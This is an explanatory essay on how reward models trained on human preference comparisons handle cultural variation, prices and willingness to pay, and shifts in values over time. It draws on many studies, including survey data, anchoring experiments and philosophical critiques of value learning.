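That is neither the shared preference nor the preference of either culture. Suppose that Ben belongs to the first culture but likes sparse posters 2 points less than his neighbours do. He then prefers the crowded poster by 0.5 points, as a typical member of the second culture does. His ratings of these two posters can't show whether he has an unusual personal taste or comes from another culture.

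To separate the parts, researchers need several people from each culture to rate the same pictures, and each person to rate many pictures. They can't use TASTE to separate the parts by country, because its ten designers live in eight countries. LAPIS, a set of 11,723 artworks, is more promising. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) reports that 552 people rated the works, that each work received about 24 ratings, and that the data include the raters' nationality, age, education and interest in art.

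Telling a general AI model who the viewer is doesn't seem an adequate substitute for such data. Li and colleagues tested 19 models that can interpret images, all from 2025 or earlier, against ratings from 438 people. With no information about the viewer, the models' judgements of quality and appeal often came closest to those of women, people aged 22 to 25, and people with a university education. Telling the models the viewer's gender, age or education often made their answers more stereotyped, especially about the feelings a picture would arouse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, predicted fear more often for women and for people with less education.

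Which part a developer needs depends on the purpose. A filter that removes ruined photographs can rely on what nearly everyone dislikes. A concert promoter needs to know what people in one city like this year, and Ben, who wants something for his own wall, needs a system that keeps track of his past choices. The promoter's case is the hardest to study with existing data because it requires ratings from a particular time and place. Wu and colleagues have designed a test in which experts would judge works by the standards of a stated era or social circle, such as poster design around the year 2000, but have not yet collected any expert judgements.

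## What can preference comparisons say about prices?

Prices vary with place and date as much as taste in posters does, but a price is a number that people can often look up. People also mean different things by "price". Suppose a bakery sells a loaf for $3. Ana would pay up to $5 for it, but she thinks $2 would be fair. The market price, the most Ana would pay and the price she thinks is fair are all different, and she hasn't made a mistake about any of them.

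The market price of a loaf is an institutional fact that exists whether or not anyone asks Ana. If she picks "$3" over "$6" as the cost, she is only reporting what she believes shops charge.

Choices reveal most about willingness to pay, the largest sum a person would give up to get something. If Ana buys the loaf at $3, it is worth at least $3 to her, and if she refuses it at $6, it is worth less than $6. More offers would narrow the range towards her limit of $5.

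Purchases reveal much less about fairness. A traveller may buy a $5 bottle of water at an airport and still think the price is outrageous. A developer who wants to know what people think is fair has to ask them and make clear that the question isn't about what shops charge.

### Scores have no currency

In two hypothetical towns, Milford and Ashby, 73% of people choose a sourdough loaf over a sliced one when both are free. A reward model trained on these choices would score the sourdough 1 point higher than the sliced loaf in both towns. But people in Milford might be willing to pay $2 extra for sourdough, and people in Ashby only 50 cents. Because the choices are the same in both towns, a developer couldn't use them to tell which town would pay more.

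Subtracting one score from another removes the arbitrary constant, but the difference still isn't in dollars. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change that. Some comparisons have to involve a known amount of money, such as a choice between a loaf and a $2 bus ticket.

A chatbot's answer can give the price of a loaf of bread in dollars, but the reward model then scores the answer, not the bread. A developer could compare answers with many different prices to find the one annotators like best. That would measure what annotators believe bread costs or what they think is fair, and it would combine the opinions of people from towns where bread costs different amounts.

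### Choices between offers with prices

Now suppose that each loaf comes with a price, and that people choose according to the utility

u = b × quality − m × price.

Here b is the utility that one unit of quality adds, and m is the utility that each extra dollar of price takes away. A person is indifferent to a one-unit improvement when b = m × (extra price), so willingness to pay for a unit of quality is b/m dollars. If people become more consistent in their choices, b and m grow in the same proportion and b/m stays the same.

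Let the difference between the two loaves be one unit of quality, and let b = 1 in both towns. In Milford m = 0.5, so people would pay 1/0.5 = $2 extra for sourdough. In Ashby m = 2, so they would pay 1/2 = $0.50. People in Ashby like sourdough just as much, but an extra dollar matters more to them, perhaps because they are poorer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the share who would choose sourdough at each extra price:

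| Extra price of sourdough | Milford | Ashby | Both towns pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| $0.50 | 68% | 50% | 59% |
| $1 | 62% | 27% | 45% |
| $2 | 50% | 5% | 27% |

The towns look the same in the first row but quite different in the others. Each town's willingness to pay is the price at which its people split 50–50.

The pooled column is harder to use. Averaging the two values of m gives 1.25, which implies a willingness to pay of 1/1.25, or $0.80. Averaging the two towns' willingness to pay gives $1.25. Neither figure is right for either town. If a bakery in Ashby charged $1.25 extra, only about 18% of people would choose the sourdough, while a bakery in Milford that charged $0.80 extra could have charged much more.

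Training fits a pooled model to the choices, not to an average of the coefficients, so its estimate of willingness to pay depends on which prices the developer showed. If half the comparisons have no price difference and half have a difference of $0.50, the best-fitting model puts willingness to pay at $0.78. If the developer uses $4 instead of $0.50, the estimate is $1.40. Both results assume unlimited data and equal numbers from each town. A conditional reward model given the town as an input could recover each town's willingness to pay, $2 and $0.50, from either set of comparisons.

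### When an irrelevant number changes the answer

The formula assumes that people already have a willingness to pay, which their choices reveal. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), gave reasons to doubt this. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. These answers gave the students a real chance of buying a product, so they had a reason to be honest.

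The digits had nothing to do with the products, but they affected the answers for all six. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Each fifth had only about 11 students, so these averages are imprecise.

The students' relative valuations were much more consistent. Over 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that each person's answers fit together but their general level depends on something irrelevant.

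Unfamiliarity with the products doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard an unpleasant noise and later named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again. Before naming any amounts, some had considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others one of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60, although everyone knew what the noise was like. Hearing the noise more did not remove the effect.

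A preference dataset that compared the two wines without mentioning money would have recorded the students' ordering correctly. Comparing dollar amounts across people would be riskier, because students in the top fifth would pay $28 on average for the ordinary wine, more than twice the $12 that those in the bottom fifth would pay for the rare one.

When people think of a price for bread, they probably have in mind what their local shop charges. If so, their willingness to pay may partly follow the market price, and a dataset that revealed it would partly reflect the shop's prices.

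### What language models' choices imply

The language model that a reward model is built on may already have learned a lot about prices. Researchers have tested this by giving language models choices between offers and calculating b/m as they would for people.

For *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), three models made 240 choices between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The table compares some of the results with those of a 2015 study of people choosing rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

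| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Gemini came closest to the human figures for the club and refunds, but its choices still implied about twice the human figure for the club and a third of the human figure for the view. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures for a sense of scale, not as correct answers. The results also depended heavily on wording. When they deleted a phrase about the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails, Llama's figure for the club fell from 1,874 to 864.

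Describing the user as a business traveller whose company would pay for everything raised Gemini's figure for the club to HK$92,562 a night. The formula helps explain this absurd figure, because it divides by m, which is close to zero when price hardly affects the choice, and so produces an enormous result. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, warns that a figure calculated this way reflects both the appeal of a feature and insensitivity to price. Amazon's Nova Micro, for example, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time even when it cost 80% more.

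Sensitivity to price can also depend on the instructions. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models given an ordinary shopping request ignored prices they could read. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, Qwen3.8-Flash chose a product about 2.3% less often for a 1% rise in its price, and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 2.7% less often. In published studies of brand sales, the average drop is 2.6%. So a model can respond realistically to prices, but only when the prompt describes the shopper.

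An accurate average can hide errors about particular groups. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank driving routes that differed in cost and time. Its rankings implied that an hour of travel was worth $7.92, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 from a study of American drivers. But GPT-4o's valuations varied much less with income than people's do. For someone earning $15 an hour, it valued an hour of travel at 45% of the wage, compared with 14–26% in the human study.

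Newer models can give consistent answers that are still far from the human figures. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise American households on whether to vote for cleaner rivers in return for a higher annual tax. The two newest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every consistency test that the researchers could score. For instance, they advised a yes vote less often as the tax rose, and never valued a larger improvement less than a smaller one it included. Yet for a household with an income of $75,000, the willingness to pay implied by their advice was about four and six times the human averages. Alexander and Kling stress that such tests show only that a model's answers are coherent. A rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, could also pass them.

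### Estimates for different countries

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the widest international comparison. The researchers asked five language models whether a user should accept a payment of between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay to an appointment, changing only the user's country across 193 countries. This measures the least a person should accept rather than the most they should pay, but it raises the same problem of local standards.

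GLM-5.2's choices implied an average price of $1.10 in African countries and $6.30 in European ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices implied $13.10 and $20.70 respectively. Average income explained 84% of the variation between countries in GLM-5.2's prices but only 24% in Mistral Large 3's. With one wording of the question, Mistral Large 3's answers implied a price of $25, the highest offer, in every country.

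These results show that some models adjust amounts to a country's wealth, but not that the amounts are right. He et al. compared the amounts with economic indicators and a national measure of patience. They had no record of what people in each country would accept for the same delay, so the models' errors cannot be calculated.

None of these studies compares a model's estimates for different years, and a fair test would be hard to design. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) points out that leaving the year out of a prompt can't remove what a model has already learned about history. A model asked to predict the price of bread in 2015 may repeat a price from its training data.

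### Reward models and auction prices

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a reward model for text encodes what things cost or what people would pay. The nearest evidence is about art prints. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?*, collected 1,596 prints that had sold at auction for €10 to €395 and grouped them into sets of six from the same price band. Three people ranked each set without seeing the prices. When two prints had sold for different amounts, at least two of the three people preferred the more expensive one only 34.7% of the time.

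The order of the pictures may account for all of this apparent preference for cheaper art. The cheaper print always came first, and the majority favoured the first picture in 65.9% of all pairs. If order were the only influence, the majority would favour the more expensive print in about 34% of pairs.

The image reward models scored each picture separately, so its position couldn't affect the score. HPSv2 scored the more expensive print higher 49.5% of the time, ImageReward 49.2% and PickScore 47.0%, about the same as guessing. All three agreed with the human majority on roughly 60% of pairs, so their scores contain some information about what people chose but hardly any about which print sold for more. It would be unfair to expect them to predict prices well, because prices within a set were close together and auction prices also depend on factors such as the artist's reputation.

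### Why dated records are better for market prices

Shops' sales records are a much better source than annotators' choices for training a chatbot on bread prices, because they include the price, place and date of each sale. An annotator has to rely on memory and may not have bought bread for a month.

Price records are also far more plentiful than preference comparisons, because national statistics offices need them to calculate the consumer price index. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a type of system that already sorts tens of millions of retail items a day. Meta's whole Community Alignment dataset has fewer than 250,000 comparisons.

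If sales are dated, a price model can be tested on sales made after its training data ended. *LLP* (2025) trained a model to price second-hand goods, using about 620,000 products, and tested it on 72,561 later ones. Preference data could support a similar test only if it recorded when people made their choices, and even then the test would be of people's opinions about prices.

Preference data are still useful for teaching a chatbot how to answer. Annotators can judge whether it should give a range, ask which town the user lives in, or admit that its figures are old. Choosing a currency is one such decision. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found that several models could usually identify a user's country from a single clue, such as the name of a local shop, but often failed to use that country's currency or units. Instructing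 the models to work out the user's background first largely solved the problem. They checked only the unit, so an answer in rupees could still have given a wildly wrong amount.

Sales records also have gaps. The price on a shelf may differ from what customers pay after discounts, and a receipt for a $3 loaf doesn't show whether the customer would have paid $5. Receipts also can't establish that $3 was fair, however many there are. A developer has to ask people whether it was, and people in Milford and Ashby may well give different answers.

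## What happens when judgements change after the data are collected?

A reward model normally receives the prompt and the responses but not the date of the choice, which makes the date a form of hidden context. If the data include choices from before and after a change in people's standards, training blends the old standard with the new one. Once the developer stops collecting data, the reward model keeps the standard of the collection period, even if people's standards later change.

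Suppose that 70% of people in a town preferred the religious condolence message in 2016, and 40% prefer it in 2026. A developer who pools equal numbers of choices from both years gets a 55–45 split in favour of the religious message. Best-of-N sampling between the two drafts then selects the religious one for everyone, although 60% of people now prefer the secular one. The secular message would be selected only if the pool contained more than twice as many new choices as old ones.

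A conditional reward model that took the year as an input could learn both standards. But if someone used it in 2030, its training data would include no human choices from that year.

### How fast do public values change?

Long-running surveys give some idea of how much a dataset might go out of date. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme to compare answers to the same question in the same country in an older and a newer year. Its 10,360 comparisons cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

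In France, 46.5% of people in 2010 agreed that there was too much worry about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. By 2020 only 17.4% agreed, a fall of almost three percentage points a year. In Bangladesh, the share who thought army rule was a good way to govern rose from 6.8% in 1996 to 39.0% in 2018, or about 1.5 points a year. The 2010 French survey came soon after a financial crisis, so part of the fall in France may reflect economic recovery rather than a lasting change in values.

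Most changes were smaller. Saha and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved along the response scale, as a fraction of its length. In about 25% of the comparisons, the answers moved by 0.03 or less, which the researchers counted as stable. In 53% they moved by between 0.03 and 0.10, and in 21% they moved by more. Opinion in Bangladesh moved by 0.25, as if everyone had shifted three-quarters of a step on the four-point scale. The surveys were different numbers of years apart, so these figures don't show how fast opinion typically changes.

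Many such shifts would make no difference to a chatbot that always gave the most popular answer. In Bangladesh, "very bad" was still the most common opinion of army rule in 2018. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the comparisons where opinion had moved. But even a small shift can change the most common answer. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common American answer about conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs changed from "not very strong" to "strong", although no answer gained or lost more than five points.

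Telling a language model the year doesn't seem to help much. Saha and colleagues asked six models to predict the survey answers for both years of each comparison, and kept the questions on which each model had shown some knowledge of the country. Where opinion had changed, a model's two predictions were both closer to the same year's real answers 80–87% of the time. Each prediction was closer to its own year's answers only 9–15% of the time. A developer who added the year to a reward model's input would therefore probably need many choices labelled by year to teach the model how judgements differ between years.

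*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language models match the most recent wave of survey answers best, and suggests that this may be because present-day annotators supplied most of the feedback. But recent text is also far more plentiful than old text, which would have the same effect.

### Judging the same patients again

People's answers also vary from one day to the next. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five planned sessions. The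 sessions were about two days apart on average and spanned up to two weeks.

Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, so anyone who completed all five sessions judged each of those pairs ten times. In one of the easier pairs, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second 10, but the second had the advantage on all seven other features. In one of the harder pairs, each patient had the advantage on four features.

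Keswani and colleagues measured response stability, which is how often a person gave their more common answer when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly. Someone who chose the first patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

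These figures don't show that anybody's values changed, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices. Under the model, a person whose scores for two patients always stayed 1.4 apart would still choose the lower-scoring patient about 20% of the time.

The researchers therefore also looked for changes in the decision rule behind the answers. For each person and session, they fitted a logistic model that estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated

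model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, the stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty answers also give only imprecise estimates of eight weights, so the models from two sessions would differ somewhat even if the person had followed the same rule in both.

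Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 who were stable on only one. When the researchers trained a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. With a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. But the pooled model made more errors than the individual models in every group, so its smaller gap is not an advantage of pooling.

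Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict answers that a person gives partly at random. But for people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on one session also tended to become less accurate on later choices. The decline was clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

Instability over two weeks is weak evidence about change between eras. The people who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, and they were judging imaginary patients. Short-term changes can also cancel out. If 12 people in 100 switch from the first patient to the second and another 12 switch the other way, 24% have changed their answer but the totals are the same, whereas in the French survey the totals changed. Part of the change between eras comes from younger generations replacing older ones, which a study of the same people over two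 weeks can't detect. Keswani and colleagues accept that preferences may change more over longer periods.

### Keeping the dimensions and updating the weights

A developer could collect a new dataset and train a new reward model every few years, but this would be expensive. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes keeping most of the old model and updating a small part of it. The method assumes that people in different periods judge by the same few dimensions but give them different weights. It learns the dimensions once, from a large dataset that records who made each choice. A person's score for a response is then

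r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K,

where each φ is how strongly the response expresses one of the K dimensions and each w is the weight that the person gives it. When values have changed, the developer puts a small selection of the old questions to a new group of people and estimates only their weights. To choose an answer, a "jury" of these individual models ranks several candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner.

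Freedman demonstrated the method with six dimensions from a modern psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The annotators were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and Freedman set their weights by hand from broad assumptions about each period. A typical 16th-century traditionalist gave equality a weight of −1.0 and authority a weight of 1.2, while a typical 21st-century progressive gave equality 1.2 and authority −0.4. Suppose an answer rates +1 on equality, −1 on authority and 0 on everything else. The traditionalist would score it −1.0 − 1.2 = −2.2, and the progressive would score it 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

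The weights that the method estimated from the simulated choices put 86–91% of pairs of answers in the right order. On a question about gender equality, the juries from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries each had a different favourite answer. A jury drawn equally from all three centuries usually chose the 16th century's favourite under two voting rules and the 20th century's favourite under two others, one of which was the Borda count, the rule that ordinary pooling approximates.

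Because Freedman generated the simulated choices from the same six dimensions, the demonstration couldn't test what happens when people start to care about something new. If a later generation came to value privacy, and none of the dimensions captured it, changing the weights couldn't represent that new value. Freedman acknowledges that researchers have validated the dimensions across present-day populations but not across time.

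The paper also shows that if a jury includes people from the last ω periods, and values move by at most δ per period, the error from out-of-date jurors is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, because the average juror is (ω − 1)/2 periods old. The same arithmetic applies to surveys. If French agreement had fallen steadily by 2.9 points a year, an average of the five latest annual surveys would overstate current agreement by (5 − 1) × 2.9 / 2 = 5.8 points. Using only the latest survey would remove this error, but a smaller sample is more likely to be unrepresentative.

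### Can old texts replace old choices?

For periods before opinion surveys, researchers have to work from texts. Several teams have trained language models only on texts from before a given date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on texts published between 1700 and 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for classical Chinese.

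These models recover some facts about their periods. When Luo and colleagues asked them about events from before their cutoff dates, Talkie explained and correctly dated 34.5% of them, and the better version of TypewriterLM 6.2%. Checking the models' moral judgements is much harder, because there were no national opinion polls in 1913 to compare them with. The models' answers rarely showed knowledge of later events, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could have entered the training data unnoticed. They also argue that using modern AI systems to train such a model for conversation, as Talkie's developers did, inevitably introduces modern habits.

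In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained separate copies of Meta's Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st. The models' answers to questions about people's view of the world tended to differ more between distant centuries than between neighbouring ones. Their answers to questions about the foundations of morality were similar across all nine centuries. The researchers suggest that basic morality may have been fairly stable. However, all the models also began with the same modern training, and the researchers admit that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) warn that models trained in the present may reproduce present-day norms when representing the past, however carefully researchers prompt or adjust them.

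Even a perfect model of the surviving texts would not model past preferences. A preference dataset records what people rejected as well as what they chose, whereas a condolence letter from 1890 shows only what its author wrote, not what else the author might have sent or whether the family liked it. Published authors were also unusual people, and nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, each of which had to be written, published and kept. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, cautions that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour and that a model of texts may not model the minds behind them.

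Asking people today about the past cannot replace judgements recorded at the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people consistently believe earlier generations were kinder and more honest. Yet survey answers about the morality of people's own time have hardly changed over the years.

### Which changes should a model follow?

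Keswani and colleagues think that a model should follow changes in people's convictions and ignore changes caused by fatigue, but their results show how hard it is to tell the two apart. The participants with the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them after judging 200 pairs of patients. Their early answers are the better guide if they were tired, but their later answers are better if they were learning.

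The usual technical remedies assume that the developer already knows why people's answers changed. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense if people have changed their minds, but if they were tired, it favours their worst answers. Treating inconsistent answers as noise risks discarding real changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that developers should also ask people for their reasons. They suggest showing some participants where their answers conflict, which would at least let people say which answer they stand by.

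Changes in a whole population's judgements raise another dispute. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* assumes that models should reflect contemporary opinion, and Freedman's method follows the choices of the newest participants. Both approaches would avoid value lock-in, where AI systems hold a society to outdated values. Freedman imagines that researchers had built a successful AI system in 1956, given it the values of the time, and seen it used as widely as chatbots are now. Its values would seem repressive today, and its use might have held back the changes that led people to see them that way.

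Qiu and colleagues object that a model that follows opinion still reinforces whatever people currently believe, including moral mistakes that nobody has noticed. They want models to anticipate moral progress, and their main example is the abolition of slavery. One of their methods extends past trends into the future. This needs care, since a straight line through the two French surveys would put agreement at an impossible −12% or so in 2030. In their own tests, which they describe as exploratory, straight-line predictions did worse than both following current values and fitting a more complicated curve. Trends are also not always progress, as with growing support for army rule in Bangladesh. Some standards, such as the one against cruelty, arguably shouldn't change with opinion at all.

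AI systems may also cause some of the changes. If a chatbot always writes secular condolence messages, people may come to find religious ones odd. The next group of annotators will choose secular messages, and a developer who retrains on their choices will take them as confirmation that the chatbot was right. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which language models that produced strongly opinionated text changed their users' beliefs. Freedman's jury does not prevent this, because a new juror's choices count equally whatever caused them.

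But not every judgement that an AI system has influenced should be discounted. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and to guess how it would judge morally contested situations. Those who interacted with Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. If research is right that this belief is false, Talkie helped them correct an error. Someone who changes their mind because a chatbot told them a relevant fact has as good a reason as if they had read it in a book. Someone who has only grown used to the chatbot's style does not, yet a preference dataset would record the same choice for both.

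## Does predicting people's judgements capture their values?

A reward model can predict people's choices without learning what they care about, because it may rely on something that merely tends to accompany it. Someone who claims that a model has captured a group's values could mean any of these:

- It predicts what members of the group will choose.
- It applies the group's standard correctly to new cases, including cases where a careless member would slip.
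- It judges as members of the group would after learning the facts and thinking the matter over.

Showing that a model predicts people's judgements takes different evidence from showing that it captures their values. Suppose people in a parish always promise prayers when they write to devout families, and their messages with prayers are usually longer than those without. A developer tests two reward models on 100 new choices the parishioners made between a message with prayers and one without, all for devout families. The message with prayers is longer in 95 of them. A model that has learned the custom will predict all 100 choices correctly, and a model that has learned to prefer long messages will predict 95.

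That test shows that both models predict well. To find out which one can apply the custom, the developer needs pairs in which a short message promises prayers and a long one doesn't, judged by people who know the custom well. The model that picks the longer message would get all of these wrong.

Testing whether a model captures the judgements people would make on reflection takes more work. After talking it over, the parishioners might decide that nobody should promise prayers they don't intend to say. A developer could give them new facts, other people's objections and examples of their own inconsistent answers, ask them again, and then check whether the model's judgements match their revised answers better than their first ones.

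### Separating a value from a surface feature

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether language models pick up the value behind a person's choices. They wrote sets of examples in which an imaginary user always prefers options that combine a certain value with a certain surface feature. In one set, a user choosing software to review legal contracts always picks software that avoids harming people and adapts to its users, instead of software that corrects its past errors and never adapts. The user might care about avoiding harm, or might just like software that adapts.

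The final question swaps the surface features, so the software that avoids harm doesn't adapt, while the other option adapts and corrects its own errors. If a model predicts that the user will choose the harmless software, its prediction follows the user's value rather than the surface features.

The benchmark uses 11 values, including justice, tradition and security. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers and followed the value 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, and every model did worse than that. Showing them 40 examples instead of a handful made no real difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

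Ashkinaze and colleagues tested language models that read examples in a prompt. They did not train any model on the choices, so the 30% does not measure how reward models perform. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Following the surface feature isn't clearly a mistake, since the examples fit both explanations equally well. The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because those models were told to follow the value.

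The main difficulty seems to be working out which value explains the choices. When people were told which value the user preferred, they predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, and language models also did well with this information. But the researchers don't report how well people do with only the examples, so we can't tell whether people would have found the value either.

For manners and taste, it is also unclear what counts as a surface feature. One candidate the researchers considered was whether an AI system uses formal titles or first names. In a town where calling a stranger by their first name is rude, a model that learned to use titles would have learned something people there value.

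### Anchoring or taste?

A model that identifies everything that affects a person's choices may still not identify which of those influences the person would want to keep. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with someone who watches a film scene and then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character wondering what to pay spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In another, a character bites into the bar, and the viewer sees whether it contains nuts.

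| What the viewer sees | What the viewer would pay |
|---|---|
| The wheel lands on £0.01 | £1 |
| The wheel lands on £100 | £3 |
| The bar has no nuts | £1 |
| The bar has nuts | £3 |

Most of us would say that the viewer likes nuts and that the wheel has biased them. Psychologists call the wheel's effect anchoring, and the students' social security numbers had a similar effect on their offers for a keyboard. But each influence adds £2, so we can't tell from the prices alone that one is a bias and the other a taste.

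Armstrong then imagines looking inside the viewer's mind. One part works out which facts matter and passes them to a second part, which sets a price. The film can also affect the second part directly. In a human-like viewer, the first part passes on information about the nuts but not about the wheel. If we assume that a person's values include only what the first part passes on, then liking nuts is a preference and the effect of the wheel is a bias.

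However, he also describes a non-human agent that would pay the same prices, but whose first part passes on the wheel and not the nuts. By the same assumption, this agent cares about the wheel and has a bias about nuts. The same choices are therefore compatible with opposite values. Telling the two cases apart requires an assumption about which mental processes count, and that assumption is itself a value judgement.

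Nobody can inspect a real person's mind so neatly, but a developer could tell people about the wheel and ask whether they want it to affect their price. Most would presumably say no, but would stand by their liking for nuts. The influence of upbringing is harder to classify. Someone who grew up around crowded posters may say that this taught them to appreciate the style, or that they are just used to it. People with the same history could reasonably give different answers.

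### Ruth Chang on what AI design gets wrong

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues that AI design rests on two mistakes about human values, and that collecting more data of the usual kind won't correct them. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng, 2025) summarises a talk in which Chang set out these mistakes.

The first mistake is to pursue a value by using a substitute that isn't itself a value. For example, a company that wants the best candidate for a job might have an algorithm look for CVs that resemble those of its current staff. The algorithm may then mark down good applicants just because their backgrounds differ. Chang thinks no such substitute can work across a wide range of circumstances. She wants developers to build small, specialised systems that process facts about value directly.

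The second mistake is to assume that one option must be better than, worse than, or equal to another. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that the options in a hard choice, such as whether to become a physician or an architect, can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and roughly as valuable overall, but neither is better and they are not equal.

The usual argument that such options aren't equal is that slightly improving one of them doesn't settle the choice. Suppose a band can't decide between a sparse poster and a crowded one, and the designer then slightly improves the lettering on the sparse one. If the posters had been equally good, the sparse one would now be better, yet the band may find the choice as hard as before.

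A single score can't represent this. If a reward model scores the posters equally and the new lettering adds 0.1 points to the sparse one, the predicted share of people who prefer the sparse poster rises only from 50% to 52.5%, but best-of-N sampling between the two will select it every time.

Chang thinks that people can resolve a hard choice by committing to an option, which gives it new value for them. The band might commit to sparse posters and make them part of its identity, which would give it a reason to choose sparse ones in future. People can also drift, which means choosing an option without committing to it. According to Cheng, Chang accepts that a machine could predict a commitment, but argues that machine and human values will diverge if nobody makes it. If a design program predicts that the band will commit to sparse posters and stops offering crowded ones, it takes away a choice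 that the band hasn't yet made.

The best reply to the first objection is that a system has to learn facts about value from some source, and people's judgements are the obvious one. Annotators who say which message is more considerate are already making a value judgement. If this reply is right, Chang has a good case against matching CVs but a weaker one against learning from people's considered judgements.

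The education writer Stephen Downes objects to Chang's argument about hard choices, saying that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. That doesn't quite answer her, because a model can weigh thousands of considerations and still output one number. A better reply seems to be that developers could keep the number but treat any two options with similar scores as a hard choice and show both to the user. This would work even if Chang is wrong about parity. The philosopher John Broome explains such cases by the vagueness of "better", and on his view a user could still reasonably want to choose for themselves.

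The remedy has drawbacks. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system facing conflicting values must weight them, break ties arbitrarily or defer to a human, and that deferring on every decision doesn't scale. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang that current AI agents can't identify options of this sort, but argues that a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. Similar scores can also mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups disagree, and a developer would want to handle those cases differently.

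Chang also claims that in a hard choice, the way the options compare never makes it permissible to toss a coin. This is plausible for choosing a career. But one of her examples of a hard choice is whether to eat cereal or a doughnut for breakfast, and tossing a coin to decide that seems fine.

### Could evolution have misled everybody?

Careful reflection won't help if the values people bring to it are unreliable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that evolution has made those values unreliable. In a thought experiment they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it.

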